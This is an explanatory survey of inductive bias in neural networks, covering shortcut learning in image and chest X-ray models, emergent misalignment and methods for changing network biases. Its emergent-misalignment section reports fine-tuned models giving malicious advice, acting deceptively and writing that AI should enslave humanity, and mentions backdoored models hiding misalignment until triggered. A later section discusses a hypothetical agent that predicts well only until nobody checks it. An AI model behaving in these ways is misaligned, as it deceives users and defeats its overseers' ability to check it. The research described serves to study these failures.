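A simplicity bias can be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which transformers preferred simplicity so strongly that researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from. *Sometimes less is more* extends this work by comparing transformers with fully connected networks on noisy parity rules, varying the amount of data and training. These experiments test the side of the tradeoff that Mingard and colleagues couldn't, where the bias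 is too strong, though parity is especially difficult for transformers.

The same things may nevertheless be easy for different architectures to learn. In experiments on logical complexity, *Cognitive Thermometers* found the same order of difficulty for LSTMs and transformers, which suggests that the order doesn't just reflect the bias of one architecture. However, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues as evidence against a simplicity bias. Measurements on GPT-2 and RoBERTa are also weak evidence about current systems, because these 2019 models are tiny compared with today's leading language models.

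### Whether simplicity explains the success

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the random-label experiment shouldn't have surprised anyone, because a flexible learner with a soft bias towards simple functions will find a simple pattern when there is one and can still fit random labels. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the experiment in 2020 with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method that can fit almost anything but strongly favours smooth functions. Micah Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues argued in 2024 that neural networks share a bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

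Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such a preference could break the tie but say it doesn't explain why the chosen function predicts well. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, while the newer accounts concern a single function's smoothness, small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting any of these properties to success on new cases. They think that calling the properties "simplicity" disguises a substantial assumption about the world as ordinary good method.

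Wilson cites a theorem that bounds a function's true risk by its training error plus a penalty that grows with the length of the function's description. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard it as essentially a form of structural risk minimization. They make a related objection to other bounds of this type, which have given useful guarantees for some large networks. These bounds require choosing a prior before seeing the data, and they are tight only if that prior gives high probability to functions that fit the data. Whether it does depends on what the data are like.

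The objection is less damaging to Mingard and colleagues, who attribute the success of networks to both structured data and a simplicity bias. Their experiments support both parts of this claim, because the bias that worked on simple targets failed on complex ones. But they chose the targets themselves, so they still need to explain why pictures, speech and other training data resemble the simple targets.

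### Why real data might suit the bias

One answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argues that people should treat simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature. He doesn't think anyone can ultimately justify this principle, but holds that induction has to start from some principle and that this is a good candidate. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. The success of neural networks might be evidence that the world is simple, but we need some independent reason to believe this before we can use it to explain their success.

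Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Scientists decide what to record, divide things into classes and put the results into a standard form. Someone who collects pictures of cats and trucks will tend to choose clear examples with the object near the middle. This process can leave patterns that a network can find, even if nobody puts them there deliberately. This explanation seems weaker for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes.

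The third approach replaces a general explanation with facts about each kind of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur across scales. Teney and colleagues reported that year that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this approach as something of a retreat because it offers no general principle. They also doubt that the regularities Batterman and Woodward describe amount to simplicity.

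The experiments fit this third approach best. A bias towards simplicity helped with simple lamp rules and probably with small pictures, but not with complex rules. We would also expect this from Norton's theory of induction.

For a small enough network, researchers can check how well its bias suits a particular task. They draw random weights many times and record how often the network happens to give the right answer in every training case. If this happens with probability *P*, and there are *m* training cases, then a bound that Mingard and colleagues use says that, approximately:

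error on new cases ≤ ln(1/*P*) / *m*

If random networks fit 64 training cases once in a million draws, the bound on error is 13.8/64, or about 22%. A learner that gives every rule the same probability would fit them once in 2⁶⁴ draws, which makes the bound 69%, higher than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin. The formula has no term for simplicity, so a preference for complex rules would give an equally good bound on data that such rules happened to fit.

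## When a network's usually successful bias misleads

A preference for simple functions helps a network when the simple rule is the right one. It can mislead when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the training labels. The network tends to use the simple feature, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the two features predict different labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of white swans from pictures of bears. Colour gives the right answer for most pictures. Shape would give it for almost all of them, but requires a more complicated rule. A program that learned to use colour will do well until it is shown a polar bear, which it will label a swan. Colour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the cases that matter later.

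### One simple feature and 249 complex ones

To test this, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature requires one piece, because its positive cases lie between 0.1 and 1 and its negative cases between −1 and −0.1. A five-slab feature requires four, because its cases lie in five bands that alternate between the classes.

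In one data set, each case had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, the experimenters randomly shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 of the others changed no predictions. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network with 2,000 hidden units that was given 249 complex features.

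The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the remaining features.

A small example shows why gradient descent favours the linear feature. Suppose two positive cases have the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two negative cases both have (−1, 0). The first feature is linear and the second has three slabs. Raising the weight on the first feature lowers the loss on all four cases. Raising the weight on the second lowers the loss on one positive case and raises it by the same amount on the other, so the loss has zero slope with respect to that weight, and the weight stays roughly where it started. A network could still use the second feature by combining several units, but the first feature soon removes most of the loss, which leaves little slope to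 drive that change. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. The weights on the linear feature end up larger than those on the three-slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

They repeated the experiment with pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

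Nothing in this data makes the digit the wrong feature to use. If someone later scrambled the vehicles and left the digits alone, these networks would do better than ones that had learned about vehicles. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading features in real data tend to be the simple ones. A more convincing reason for their criticism is that a network that used all the features would be much harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them at once. The attacks they computed put over 99% of the allowed change into the simple feature. Shuffling the complex features also left the networks' confidence practically unchanged, so someone monitoring confidence would get no warning that most of the evidence now contradicted the answer.

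### When the simple feature is the worse one

A further experiment makes the bias harder to excuse. Shah and colleagues placed 10% of the cases in a middle zone where the linear feature gave no information about the label, so the best possible rule based on that feature was right 95% of the time. The other features, with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly.

The networks relied on the blurred feature anyway. They scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new cases and dropped to 50% when the experimenters shuffled that feature. Networks trained without it scored 100%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not help.

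On the training cases, however, the same networks scored between 98% and 99.9%, which is higher than the blurred feature alone would allow, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Two solutions therefore fitted the training data almost equally well, one based on the seven-slab features and the other on a simple rule with a long list of exceptions, and training found the second. The fault lies with the bias, because the new cases came from the same environment as the training cases and the data contained everything needed for a perfect score.

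It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that demonstrations of this kind use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They provide a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer. In an ordinary photograph, no one can list the features and count the cuts each requires.

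### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption among researchers that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers made 1,280 test pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognized when shown them separately.

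People saw each picture for three tenths of a second and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The usual score for this test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets it out, is

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape.

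A preference for simplicity could explain the preference for texture only under some definitions of simplicity. A network can identify a texture from a small patch, so texture is simple in one sense. But texture consists of fine detail, so a network that relies on it has a weak simplicity bias by Chang and colleagues' measure. Shah and colleagues count texture as a simple feature and shape as a complex one, so they would describe the same network as having a strong simplicity bias.

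ImageNet itself also encourages networks to rely on local detail, because they can do well on it using local detail alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified network that processed only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one patch to another. Its five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes mostly intact but made the textures useless as clues. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 81% on the shape test instead of 22%. It also coped better with most kinds of noise and distortion, though not with blur. The architecture was the same, so it cannot have forced the network to prefer texture. But the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%,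 because texture had been a good clue there. (Training on both kinds of picture, and then briefly on the ordinary ones, raised it to 76.7%.)

Whether the original network made a mistake depends on how we judge success. The experimenters told their human participants that there was "no right or wrong answer", and a cat with an elephant's skin is neither animal. The networks classify these pictures differently from people, which matters to someone who wants a model of human vision. For an engineer, the better evidence of a fault is that the original network lost more accuracy than the retrained one when noise disturbed the fine detail.

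### How newer vision models score

Standard image networks still favour texture over shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that models such as ResNet-50 typically choose texture 70–80% of the time. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested newer models on small images with conflicting shape and texture cues. Standard models still relied mainly on texture, while models trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports shape-based models, after training that imitated human visual development. How much a model favours texture now depends heavily on its training, so no single figure describes current vision models.

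The score itself has also drawn criticism. It leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network that names the shape in 10 pictures out of 100, the texture in 30 and something else in 60 gets the same 25% as one that names the shape in 25 and the texture in 75. *Visual Anagrams* describes a version of the test that keeps the texture only on the object. This change shouldn't affect a network's ability to see shapes, yet it raised ordinary networks' scores as much as training on repainted pictures raised scores on the original test. Some of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore come from ignoring backgrounds. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* adds that the supposed texture can contain outlines. Geirhos and colleagues made their "bottle" texture from many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to the shape of the little bottles.

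### X-rays that give away the hospital

Shortcuts matter more in medicine than in sorting photographs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested the networks on new patients from the same places and on patients from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect network would get 1.

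A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Radiologists had reported signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one, without looking at the images, would produce an AUC of 0.861.

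Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from each. The network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers tested whether the pneumonia networks exploited this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the distribution of cases between the institutions changed.

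| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well everywhere. The more it helped, the better the network scored on X-rays from its training hospitals, and the larger the gap between those scores and its scores in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

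Using the hospital as a clue was reasonable, because it did predict pneumonia. A doctor who knew that a third of the patients on a ward had pneumonia would also take that into account. The fault lay in the measure of success, which mixed patients from both places, so a network could raise its score by sorting them by hospital. Within Mount Sinai, the network trained on both institutions scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for a network trained on one institution. Within the NIH, the scores were 0.733 and 0.750. The additional data had produced an impressive overall score but almost no improvement in telling sick from healthy patients at the same hospital.

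Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and inpatients had pneumonia more often, so a network could use the department to help predict the disease. Zech's team later found out that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with the colours inverted. The team also describes a shortcut that could work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. A network that relied on tubes might pass every test and still be useless in an emergency room, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have tubes yet.

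### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

During the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any difference between the sources, even one irrelevant to medicine, separated the two classes perfectly. A network trained on this data set did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on images from Spain.

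DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop in performance. They tried simpler models, which transferred no better. They also considered whether the published X-rays showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

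They then edited the images. They swapped the markers that show left and right between a healthy patient's X-ray and a sick patient's. The healthy patient's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the sick patient's odds fell by a factor of nearly 300. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

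The networks made some use of the lungs, since maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted them. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. Even the half of the performance that remained in Spain may come partly from shortcuts that work in both places. For example, networks can recognize a patient's sex at any hospital, which would help if more men than women in both data sets had the disease.

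### What the X-rays show about bias

Proving that a network has a bad inductive bias requires showing that it could have learned a better rule that fitted the data about as well. Shah and colleagues did this by deleting the simple feature. DeGrave's first data set can't be used to show this, because the source of an image predicted the label perfectly and the state of the lungs almost certainly did not. Any learner that tries to fit its data would have used the source. The simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an existing network, also failed, which is further evidence that the problem wasn't specific to one network.

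Later work also attributes much of the problem to the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to find particular shortcuts in a data set, which showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation doesn't guarantee that a network will work on new sources, though. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks only on Spanish images, from two collections in the same region published by a shared team, and these also did badly on images from elsewhere. More X-rays from the same sources would not help, but *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that less biased data can help.

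The networks lacked a bias that every radiologist has. Zech and colleagues point out that standard image networks have no built-in knowledge that pneumonia is in the lungs. A radiologist, who knows this, would give almost no prior probability to a rule about the corner of the picture, however well it fitted the data. This knowledge is local in Norton's sense, and no general preference for simple or smooth functions can replace it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people always define the task, which is not inherent to the data. The labels did not specify whether the network's task was to recognize pneumonia or to recognize patients who, for whatever reason, were likely to have it.

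### Bad behaviour that spreads

The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model, that is, train a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

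All the training examples were about code. They fitted both the rule "put security holes in code" and the rule "harm people whenever possible", and the model behaved as if it had learned something closer to the second. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

The control experiments narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither group became misaligned, so insecure code alone isn't enough to produce the effect. A third group, trained to accept harmful requests as a "jailbroken" chatbot does, didn't show the broad misbehaviour either. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that the models trained on secretly insecure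 code, unlike the jailbroken ones, typically kept refusing explicitly harmful requests.

The effect varies a good deal between models and questions. In the 2026 paper, Betley and colleagues observed misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases, in models that included GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

People also disagree about how broad the misbehaviour is. Later experiments used other kinds of narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and critics have objected that a model that goes on to give bad advice about other things has not generalized very far. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes distinguishing several levels of generalization and excluding some of the questions that researchers use. Soligo replied to one critic that the dispute is about definitions, and that her team counts a move from medical to non-medical questions as a change of domain.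 On either definition, the models went beyond what their training examples required.

### Why the general solution is easier

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, treat the effect as a case study of inductive bias. They first had to show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* explains that they trained models on bad medical advice and added a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for any change in the models' behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, so a narrow solution existed even though ordinary training did not produce it.

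They then compared the two solutions and found the general one "measurably more stable and more efficient". A solution is more stable if small disturbances to it do less damage, and more efficient if a change of a given size reduces the loss by more. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes the finding as a consistently lower loss for the general solution, even on the narrow data. If so, the two solutions don't fit the narrow data equally well, and the difference in loss would favor the general one under gradient descent even without a bias toward simplicity.

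Another possible explanation is that the general rule is simpler. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice if the question is about medicine", much as the shortest lamp rule involved only one switch. But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, and pretraining has given the model a language of its own. Some researchers explain emergent misalignment by personas, which are characters the model learned to imitate from human writing. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites one study that traced the effect to models adopting misaligned personas and another that found an internal "evil persona" feature strongly active in misaligned models. If a model already has something like a single word for "malicious person", then activating it is a short way to fit the examples, so the simplicity and persona explanations are compatible.

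Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the training process, the original model and the data separately. They varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different low point of the loss, where the model would fit the narrow examples and behave better in general, but found no strong cases. They could also use the original model's internal activity on the test questions to predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and the unrelated test questions. These results suggest that much of the bias came from pretraining, though the few schedules they tried may have missed a better solution.

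The model's generalization may have been reasonable. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage someone's code usually mean harm, so a reader who knew only that about a character would expect bad advice from him too. The control with the security class fits this reading, because an honest purpose removed the grounds for suspicion. But an inference that is reasonable about a person can still be a disastrous way to set a product's behaviour, as it was here. The developers wanted the model to change in only one respect, and their examples didn't show that.

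### Whether networks start from the wrong prior

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2020 that the problem isn't limited to particular data sets. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that he thinks naively fitting a neural network to data uses the "wrong" prior, and that this is a safety issue. Suppose every husky in the training pictures stands on snow. A network will readily learn the rule "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white". A person would find that rule crazy and prefer one about a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, even without having seen a husky before.

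A wrong prior makes networks need more data and generalize in ways that people would not endorse. Christiano noted that this might not be a safety problem in itself, because every AI system built from networks would have the same handicap. One of his two reasons to worry anyway is that the handicap could affect some systems more than others. An AI with a simple goal may never face the questions on which the prior does worst, while an AI that tries to serve people's real interests can't avoid them.

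The other reason concerns very broad priors such as Solomonoff's. In a clumsy programming language that requires typing each character ten times, the shortest explanation of some data might be a small translator for a better language, followed by a program in that language. Christiano argued that the simplest accurate hypothesis might similarly be an agent that reasons about the world with a better prior than the one used to select it. Such an agent could have its own goal and predict well only because doing so served that goal. Once nobody could check its predictions, it might stop predicting well. Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice.

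The best reply comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that a system which behaves well throughout training and then turns against people would have to compute a function with a sudden change in it. Networks tend to learn functions that change gradually, so they should be unlikely to learn this one by default. The work on emergent misalignment gives the reply some support, since models learned to behave badly in general more easily than they learned to behave badly only on medical questions.

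But a model whose behaviour changes only gradually could still behave very differently on questions that people can't check, if those questions are very different from the ones in training. Networks can also learn to change their behaviour abruptly when training rewards this. For example, Betley and his colleagues trained models with a backdoor, so that the misalignment stayed hidden unless a trigger appeared. And a preference for uniform behaviour helps only when the behaviour it spreads is good, whereas in the medical case it spread harmful advice.

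Christiano's husky example is also closer to the X-ray case than to the blurred-feature experiment. If every husky stands on snow, the labels fit the snow as well as they fit the dog, and people choose the dog because they already know about animals. The network's prior is wrong compared with theirs. Someone who had never seen an animal and had only the labelled pictures might well have picked the snow.

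## Attempts to correct the biases of neural networks

Engineers who find that a network has learned the wrong rule can change the network, its training data, or the loss function. Each of these has worked in some tests. Many of the corrections required someone to know beforehand what the network was getting wrong, and a correction aimed at one distribution shift may not work under another.

### Searching for a better activation function

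A network's preference for simple functions depends heavily on its activation function, so replacing that function should change the preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for a suitable activation function for each data set. The program represents a function by its values at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. The curve can be smooth, jagged or wavy, so the search isn't limited to shapes that resemble the usual ReLU.

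The search repeats three steps:

1. Give a small network new random weights, and split the training data into two parts.
2. Train the network's weights on the first part, keeping the activation function fixed.
3. Measure the loss on the second part, and move each height on the curve a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Because the weights and the split keep changing, the curve can't succeed by suiting one particular network. After the search, Teney's team fixed the curve, trained a new network with it in the ordinary way, and compared it with a ReLU network. The search takes a lot of compute, so they used small fully connected networks and didn't try it on large models.

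The search found almost nothing better than ReLU for classifying standard image collections. It ended at a curve very similar to GeLU, an already popular smooth variant, when it started from ReLU, and it found wave-like curves that did about as well when it started from a flat line. Teney and colleagues suggest that because researchers developed these networks largely on image tasks, they had already found a nearly optimal design by trial and error.

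The results changed when the networks had to give the class of the same pictures as a single number. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right class number than to any other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
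|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same data set | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four data sets together | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

On this task, more accurate networks also tended to compute more complex functions. Teney and colleagues measured complexity as the total amount a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training cases. An output that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 moves by 3, while one that goes 0, 0.5, 1 moves by 1. But the task is rather artificial. CIFAR-10 numbers its car class 1 and its truck class 9, so similar vehicles need very different outputs.

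Tables of data provide more natural evidence. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar pictures usually show the same kind of thing. On 16 real data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Learned activation functions closed this gap. Networks that also applied a separate learned function to each column did better still and sometimes beat the trees. These networks drew sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, as C4.5 does, so the search had given them something like a decision tree's bias. On some data sets, however, a simple function was best and ReLU already did well.

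ReLU networks also struggle with arithmetic that wraps around, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 27, so that 20 + 10 gives 3. They often memorize the training sums long before they get new ones right, a delay researchers call grokking. A network with a learned, wave-like activation function reached high accuracy on new sums about ten times sooner. However, some networks with learned functions became less accurate when training continued, while ReLU networks that had learned the rule stayed accurate.

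### Correcting a shortcut through the activation function

The team also tried to correct a shortcut, using collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in which both parts predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and when only the photograph predicted the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

To find an activation function that favoured photographs, the experimenters changed the third step of the search to measure the loss on collages whose digits were unrelated to the label. The resulting networks made more use of the photographs, but they were less accurate than networks trained on data where only the photographs mattered. They also went back to relying mainly on the digits if trained long enough.

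Improving the results on tables or arithmetic did not require diagnosing a bias, because ordinary held-out cases showed which curves worked. In the collages, ordinary held-out cases would have contained the same coincidence as the training data, so the experimenters had to know about the shortcut and build cases where it failed. Anyone with enough of those cases could train on them directly.

How well a learned activation function transfers to other data depends on the tasks. A single function learned jointly on 22 algorithmic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. But when Teney and colleagues tested functions learned on one image dataset on another, eight of the twelve combinations did worse than ReLU. The function learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%.

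### Practice on invented languages

Teney searched for whatever bias worked. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead chose a bias in advance and tried to install it in a network. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had built a Bayesian learner whose prior favours languages with short definitions, and it can learn many of them from ten or fewer examples. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with the same preference.

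They used meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that it can learn new tasks quickly. In each round, they drew a language at random from a prior similar to Yang and Piantadosi's, so languages with short definitions came up more often. They trained a copy of the network on some strings from the language and tested it on others. Then they adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the weights should be a good starting point for learning any language the prior favours.

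An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score on 56 formal languages, while the meta-trained network needed almost as few as the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained network was also much faster, never taking more than five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The installed bias reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. The effect could be larger with less data. In an earlier version of the work, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with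 the bias and 57.4 without it. The bias never substantially increased perplexity.

The meta-trained network was also usually better at following long chains of phrases, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". McCoy and Griffiths had expected this improvement because their prior included a rule for repeating a pattern any number of times. When they removed that rule and repeated the meta-training, the network was worse at formal languages that needed the rule and, on average, at the English sentences too.

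A second prediction failed. The prior also included a rule for copying strings, which they thought explained why the network more readily predicted a sentence it had just seen. Removing the rule did not change this tendency. They conclude that the method reliably installs the intended bias for formal languages but has less predictable effects on English, which is very different from anything in the meta-training.

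### Whether the network acquired the intended bias

A network can learn faster after this practice without having acquired a preference for short definitions. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) meta-trained networks on 5,000 formal languages, favouring simple languages in some runs and complex ones in others. If networks absorb the preference in their practice data, the two kinds of run should produce different learners. Both kinds did much better than ordinary networks, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

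More surprisingly, practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. In one such language, each string has some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then the same number of Cs, as in AABBCC. A network has to count to master this language, and Goodale and colleagues think practice gives the network a counter that it can reuse on other languages. Practice on languages that need no counter helped little. Practice also didn't help GRUs, a related type of network that can't learn to count in this way.

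This explanation is compatible with the experiments in which McCoy and Griffiths removed a rule from the prior, since a network that is never trained on repetition may not develop a mechanism for it. But Goodale and colleagues didn't look for counters inside their networks, and they admit that their "complex" runs favoured languages of medium complexity.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths didn't install a prior at all. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. Meta-training only moves the network's starting point, and nothing in the loss keeps the network close to it. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after a small, fixed number of passes through the data. When Well's team let training continue,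 the network increasingly overfitted its training strings and did worse on new ones.

By Mitchell's definition, a favourable starting point is still an inductive bias. The more important objection is that it isn't the bias McCoy and Griffiths intended. Well's team tested this by training the network on 1,000 strings of As followed by an equal number of Bs, none with more than 16 As. The network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. It also correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but for longer strings it always predicted the end too soon. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right at any length.

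How serious this failure is depends on the environment. In the distribution that produced the training strings, each additional A has a probability of 2/3, so only about one string in five million has more than 38 As. An environment with many long strings would expose the failure immediately. But the network's predictions were also less accurate than the Bayesian learner's when Well and colleagues weighted every string by its true probability, so its errors weren't limited to extremely rare strings. They tested one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths published, though they expect the others to behave similarly.

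### Formal languages before English

Engineers can also train larger language models on artificial strings from formal languages before training them on ordinary text. This first stage, called pre-pretraining, does not require the repeated copying that meta-learning does.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) expected the best practice languages to have nested structure, as sentences do, and rules that a transformer can apply to strings longer than those in training. The most useful language they tried consists of many kinds of brackets. Every opening bracket must be closed, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}, much like the relations between words in some Swiss German sentences.

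Researchers trained a transformer with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of web text (tokens are words or pieces of words). Training it first on about 30 million tokens of brackets reduced its loss on new text and made it better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Starting with the same amount of ordinary text didn't improve its grammar. Starting with random strings increased the loss, so the structure of the initial data mattered. Too much initial training also did harm, and a language of copied strings never improved the loss.

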